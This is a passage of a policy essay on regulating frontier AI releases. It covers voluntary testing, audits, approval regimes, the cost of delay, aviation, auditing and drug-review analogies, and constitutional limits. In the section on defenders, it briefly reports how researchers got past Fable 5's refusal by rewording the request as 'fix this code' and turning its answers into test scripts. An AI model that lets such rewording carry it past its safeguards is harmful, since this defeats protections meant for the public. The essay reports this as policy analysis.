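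Open-weight models fit poorly into all these designs, because audits every six months and orders that expire depend on someone still being able to change the model. Ball judged in a 2025 paper that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks at the time, and left future cases to whatever system of governance emerged. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights would count as a change that requires a new risk report. An emergency order would cover modified copies, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them, so an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

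### A dangerous finding ten days before launch

Suppose a very large American company plans to launch a closed model on 20 March. On 10 March its safety staff discover that the model, with new software around it, can break into realistic copies of power companies' networks without human help. Engineers write a filter that seems to stop these attacks. The safety staff want six weeks to test the filter, but a competitor is about to launch, and the chief executive prefers to keep to the date.

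**Voluntary testing.** CAISI has had the model since 1 March under its agreement with the company. It may find the same ability itself, or the company may mention it, though the published terms don't require the company to. If CAISI finds out, it can tell the company and other officials, and the power companies may get a warning. Only the chief executive or the board can stop the launch, unless the government uses export controls again. The public learns whatever the company chooses to publish.

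**Mandatory disclosure.** Under a law like California's, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases the model. It could publish the summary, with sensitive details removed, and release the model on the same morning, 20 March. A worried employee could alert the state's attorney general before then. If the company's framework ruled out such a release, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, but probably only after customers had the model.

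**Mandatory audit without a veto.** An Illinois-style annual auditor might not hear of the finding for months. A verification organisation under the FRONTIER Act has continuous access, so suppose it sees the finding and decides on 12 March that its last favourable assessment no longer holds. It has seven days, until 19 March, to report this to the government and the company. The company then has until 26 March to reply, and the organisation has until 2 April to say whether the reply is good enough. The launch falls during this exchange, and nobody involved has the power to postpone it.

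If the organisation decided on 12 March that the risk was imminent, it would have to tell the commerce secretary by 15 March. He could then use the bill's emergency power to suspend the launch before the 20th, restrict the model to approved users or require the company to keep the filter on. If he hesitated or trusted the company's engineers, the launch would go ahead.

**Approval.** The company applied for approval in January and is either waiting for an answer or already has one. If the law requires applicants to report new evidence, the authority learns of the finding within a day or so and can withhold or suspend its approval. The company has to show that the filter works, so the authority doesn't have to prove that a disaster is near. Without the reporting requirement, officials might not know about the finding, and an approval granted on 5 March would still be valid on the 20th. The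 public may learn less than under mandatory disclosure, since applications often contain trade secrets.

If the filter works, the company was right to keep to its date, and the approval regime would delay a useful product while officials confirmed what its engineers already believed. If the filter fails, the company can switch the model off after the first attacks, but some power companies may already have been attacked. If the company planned to publish the weights instead, it could not switch the model off after release, so only the decision before 20 March would matter.

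Nobody can test the filter properly in ten days in either case. A law could deal with this by making an auditor's warning automatically delay the release for a short period, for example two or three weeks, while the authority decides whether to issue an order. The auditor would not have a permanent veto, and companies whose auditors found nothing serious would not have to wait. Each false alarm would cost the company a few weeks of sales, so the law would also need to penalize careless warnings and protect auditors who gave a reasonable warning that turned out to be wrong.

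## What would mandatory review cost, and could it be lawful and independent?

A month's wait costs an AI company more than it would cost most manufacturers, because a frontier model doesn't stay at the frontier for long.

### The cost of waiting

Dean Ball argued in June, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that a company earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and its profit margin shrinks. His move to OpenAI, which he discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, gives him a stake in the issue. But Axios reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, which fits his account because a company can charge such a premium only while customers can't get something similar elsewhere.

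Suppose a model has a six-month lead over its rivals and earns $300 million a month during that time. If review delays its release by 30 days and the rivals' launch dates don't change, the developer loses a sixth of its lead and $300 million of the $1.8 billion it would have earned. With a three-month lead, it would lose a third of both.

If the rivals also have to wait 30 days, every launch moves back a month and the company keeps its six-month lead. It earns the same $1.8 billion, one month later. Customers are worse off, though, because nobody can sell them the better model during that month. A rule for everyone therefore moves much of the cost from the careful company to the public.

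A review can also overlap with a limited release. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for two months while selected organisations used it to fix their software. A 30-day review during those months wouldn't have delayed the public launch if Anthropic had submitted the safeguards for the public version early enough.

A withdrawal after launch is more disruptive than a wait, because customers may already have built products around the model. After the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In June FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic's shares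 began trading in November, so the shutdown doesn't seem to have done lasting harm to its access to investors.

Ball also points out that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. This is a good argument against restricting a model indefinitely to a government list of customers, but a much weaker one against a review with a deadline, after which the company can sell to anyone.

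Delay can also hurt people who need the model for defence. Willison (2026) cites Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who argued that the June order harmed American cyber defence. By her account, the researchers who reported the jailbreak asked Fable 5 to review the security of software with known or deliberately planted flaws. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Defenders make the same request to repair their own software.

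Whether a delay helps or hurts defenders depends on what attackers already have. If a closed model is much better at hacking than anything else available, a delay keeps it from criminals too. If criminals already have a tool that is nearly as good, the delay mostly holds back defenders. A regulator could reduce this harm by giving hospitals, power companies and the maintainers of widely used software access to the model during the review, though any such list will miss some small organisations that need help.

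### Small companies and foreign rivals

Review costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough continuing audit would cost several million dollars a year. A $3 million audit would take 0.03% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but 6% for one that brings in $50 million. A start-up may also have no older model to sell while it waits for review. Secret rules also favour the large companies that officials consult.

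*Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. It raises the concern that only a few companies' models would pass review. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board.

Spending thresholds can deal with much of the financial problem. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026) would require a yearly audit only for companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. A $3 million audit would add less than 1% to that annual spending. But the bill's lowest tier depends only on training compute, and later modifications of an existing model count towards the total. A start-up that adapts another developer's very large model might therefore have to publish a risk report.

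Foreign competition is harder to deal with. After the June order, Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might move to models from their own countries, though it noted that Europe had no real alternative. DeepLearning.AI said that countries that lose access have a strong reason to build their own models or find a less restrictive supplier. Both were writing about a sudden cut-off. A short review that applied equally to every customer would give foreign customers less reason to leave.

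Even so, a short wait can use up most of a lead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and the comparable Kimi K3 appeared on 17 July. A 30-day wait would have cut the time Anthropic had the better product from 38 days to eight.

Congress could apply the same rule to every model sold in the United States, wherever its developer is based, as it does with medicines. Chinese companies would then also have to wait before selling there. For an open-weight model, the law could stop American cloud companies from offering it before a review, but it couldn't stop people from downloading it or foreign companies from using it. Limiting that advantage would take an agreement with other governments, including China's.

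### When Boeing checked its own planes

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft makers approve parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, and for decades it delegated work this way while flying became much safer.

The system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Late in development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key officials at the agency didn't learn of the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this approval work said they perceived undue pressure.

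An AI regulator would face the same shortage of engineers, and companies can change a model even later than Boeing changed its software. Approvals would therefore need to expire after important changes to the model, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit conclusions.

After the crashes, Congress required the aviation agency to approve the people Boeing chose for this work and strengthened their protection from interference. AI companies could avoid part of the problem by using outside assessors, as Anthropic does with METR. But AI has no accepted equivalent of aviation's numerical standard, under which a failure that would destroy the plane should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Without one, a reviewer under pressure could more easily justify approving a model.

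### When companies pay their auditors

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so an auditor who challenged the accounts put both payments at risk.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but the act made independent directors responsible for hiring them and required the lead audit partners to change every five years. It also created a public board to inspect audit firms, which had previously reviewed one another.

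The board's staff found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, although they chose many of those audits because the work seemed risky. Some KPMG staff also cheated from 2015 to 2017 by obtaining confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from current and former board employees. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty. An AI tester who moved to a frontier company could similarly bring secret test questions.

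Changing how auditors are paid might help more. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured factory pollution. The factories normally chose and paid their auditors. The researchers instead assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they visited polluted less. A judgement about catastrophic risk is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, but the result still supports paying AI auditors from a levy.

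Giving companies a choice of competing auditors, as Ball proposes, makes this more important. *The Inspector*, from thesythesis.ai, compares the audits in the draft Great American AI Act to the credit rating system that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Under that system, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and could look for one that would give a higher rating.

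*The Inspector* also argues that auditing a frontier model takes the same skill as building one, which would make independent oversight impossible. But CAISI and AISI have found serious flaws in models that neither could have built. The argument is stronger when an auditor has to conclude that a model is safe, because that requires knowing what else could go wrong.

### What a veto did for medicines

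In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly found the application inadequate. Each time, the company had to submit more evidence and the agency's 60-day limit started again. The company pressed her and her superiors to decide, but she did not approve the drug. Doctors then linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States.

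The company had the burden of showing Kelsey that thalidomide was safe, and it couldn't take the application to a more lenient agency.

The same power also delayed useful drugs, and by the 1970s critics complained that many reached British patients years before American ones. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees so the agency could hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Review times roughly halved over the next decade. The fees may make the agency more eager to please the industry, but a company can't punish it by hiring a different one.

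A regulator with a veto can still be captured by the industry it oversees. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after its outside experts had overwhelmingly rejected the evidence that it worked. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely officials had worked with the manufacturer.

An AI regulator could copy drug review's fees, deadlines and requirement that companies produce evidence, but not its pace. A drug company can survive a ten-month review because it usually has years of patent protection left after approval, while a typical lead in AI lasts less than ten months. Clinical trials also give more assurance than tests of a model, because some users will deliberately try to make a model fail, which patients don't do with a drug.

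Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would rely mainly on public examiners. The government would test models and judge whether each company's safety framework was adequate. Accredited private auditors might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Companies couldn't shop for a lenient examiner, but officials would have more power, and the Constitution limits how they could use it.

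### Would approval restrict free speech?

The First Amendment makes it hard for the US government to require permission before someone speaks. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint, and courts usually distrust it more than punishment after the speech. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

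It is unclear whether an AI model counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in a form other people can read and discuss. They think it probably also protects text that people produce with a model's help, as an extension of their own speech, but probably not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on any of these questions.

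Mark and Scher, who both work at organisations concerned with AI risk, expect courts to uphold an approval regime even if they treat models as speech. Courts already accept some licensing schemes that affect expression, including permits for events in public parks. If a scheme gives officials discretion over what people can say, it generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government has to justify a refusal.

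This last requirement could conflict with a system modelled on medicine approval, where the company has to prove its product is safe. Congress could make the company submit the evidence but require the regulator to defend any refusal in court. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to justify an emergency order. The June order against Anthropic met few of these conditions, so it would be a poor model for a licensing law.

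Whether mandatory review is lawful also depends on the kind of danger being tested. Testing whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon comes closer to regulating what the model says than testing whether it can break into a network, which mostly concerns what it does. If a court saw the weapons test as regulating speech, the government would need to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

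That is difficult but possible. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving certain help to terrorist groups, even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think some courts may find the loss of human control over AI too abstract to justify restrictions, but they consider help with biological weapons closer to the 2010 case.

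Critics could also argue that mandatory safety tests censor models indirectly. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can have side effects, including changes to its political slant. A regulator can reduce this problem by testing for narrowly defined dangers and letting the company decide how to address them. A law that blocked models because of their political opinions would almost certainly fail in court.

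### Why Congress would have to act

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that an agency would therefore need a new law to give it the power to approve AI models.

Older laws on economic sanctions are also difficult to rely on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the government could have used sanctions against Fable 5 instead of export controls. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the government from restricting "informational materials" under the emergency law behind many sanctions, and these materials arguably include a model's answers.

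The government might also argue that access to a model amounts to an export because users can copy its abilities through distillation (training another model on its answers). According to the essay, this argument is weak because under the Commerce Department's own rules, potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

A new law would also have to let the regulator move quickly. American agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. This can take more than a year, and several new models may be on sale by then. Congress could specify the dangers, deadlines and rights of appeal in the law, and let the regulator update the technical tests through a faster process.

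### A regulator the president can fire

Congress used to protect some regulators by letting the president dismiss them only for serious failings. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. President Trump had fired its two Democratic members because keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The Court ruled for him six to three on 29 June and overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent.

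The reasoning would almost certainly apply to an AI regulator. An agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", and the president must be able to remove the officials who lead it. An agency that could block a model's release or fine its developer would be exercising executive power in this sense.

The Court argued that presidential control makes government more accountable, because voters know whom to blame for a bad decision. It also said that agencies shielded from the president still face political pressure and may become more dependent on Congress. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling would disrupt agencies Congress had designed to use nonpartisan expertise, according to ABA Journal.

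The ruling leaves some room for independence. The Supreme Court noted that not every office Congress creates exercises executive power, and cited powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress do its work. Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of a testing institute from removal if the institute only reports its findings. That protection would be harder to defend if the institute's warning automatically delayed a release, because the warning would then bind a private company.

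Congress probably couldn't give an AI regulator's leaders the same job protection as the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because the regulator would lack the Fed's history. The Court upheld the governors' protection the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

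The position of technical staff is less certain because the Court didn't decide how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials from removal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's broad language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If so, a president might be able to remove the testers as well as the official who acts on their findings.

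If Congress ignored the ruling and gave a regulator protected from dismissal a veto over AI releases, a court could end the protection and leave the veto under the president's control, which the law was meant to prevent. When the Court has found a limit on dismissal unconstitutional, it has usually removed only that limit and left the rest of the law in place, as it did in 2010 with the board that Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect auditors.

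The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead limit how an agency acts, by requiring a minimum number of members to be present or more votes than the president's party has on the board. For example, if a five-member AI board had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to block a model, those three couldn't block one alone.

But the president could fire the other two members and leave their seats empty, and the board could not block any release. If companies instead needed four votes to release a model, the same dismissals would stop every release. Congress would have to choose which outcome was less dangerous, and might need a separate emergency procedure.

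The ruling doesn't restrict how states protect their own regulators. If its constitution allowed, New York could give its AI office more independence than a federal office would have. But the FRONTIER Act would remove much of the New York office's role by replacing state rules on catastrophic risk.

### Punishing disfavoured companies

A president who controls an AI regulator could hold up a critic's model and approve a rival's. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. In its IPO filing, the company warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, but the government had already switched off Anthropic's best models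 once.

Approval powers in other industries have raised similar suspicions. In July 2025 Paramount, which owned the broadcaster CBS, agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over the editing of an interview. At the time, Paramount needed the Federal Communications Commission to approve its merger with Skydance, which the commission did about three weeks later. Paramount said the settlement was unrelated to the merger. The commission judges such deals by the "public interest", a standard so broad that outsiders can't easily tell whether politics affected a decision.

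Several safeguards would make misuse harder, though each has a weakness:

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The law lists the dangers that justify blocking a model | Blocking a model for its opinions or its maker's politics | Officials stretch the meaning of a listed danger |
| Every company faces the same tests and pass marks | Singling out one company | Officials choose a test that they know one company will fail |
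| Testers make a written finding before officials act | Acting on a phone call or a grudge | The president puts pressure on the testers |
| Orders expire unless officials justify them again | Keeping a model off the market indefinitely | A few weeks' delay still gives a rival the lead |
| A court can quickly review the evidence, including secrets | Claiming a danger that doesn't exist | Judges defer too readily on national security |
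| Officials publish their reasons after some months | Hiding favouritism | The favoured company has already benefited |

Court review is the most important safeguard because it lets a company enforce the others. A judge would have to act within days, since a ruling after six months would come too late to preserve a model's lead over competitors. Emergency orders could take effect at once, but officials should have to show a judge their evidence soon afterwards.

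Without a law, officials can still apply pressure, as they did to Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Ball complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*.

An informal request can delay a model as effectively as an order, but it may leave no written reasons and nothing to appeal against. Companies have some protection from a 2024 Supreme Court decision, which held unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But to use it, an AI company would have to sue a government that might be a major customer, and show that the request was really a threat and that the case involved protected speech.

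Informal pressure therefore carries much of the same danger as a formal power, with fewer checks. A law could make things worse if it added a veto and left the pressure in place, because officials could hint that a company's next application depended on its cooperation. Congress would need to restrict both the veto and the informal pressure. It could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a release and report it to Congress within 30 days, and it could bar agencies from penalising companies that refuse. Under such a law, there would have been a record of who asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, why, and on what evidence, even though the company agreed.
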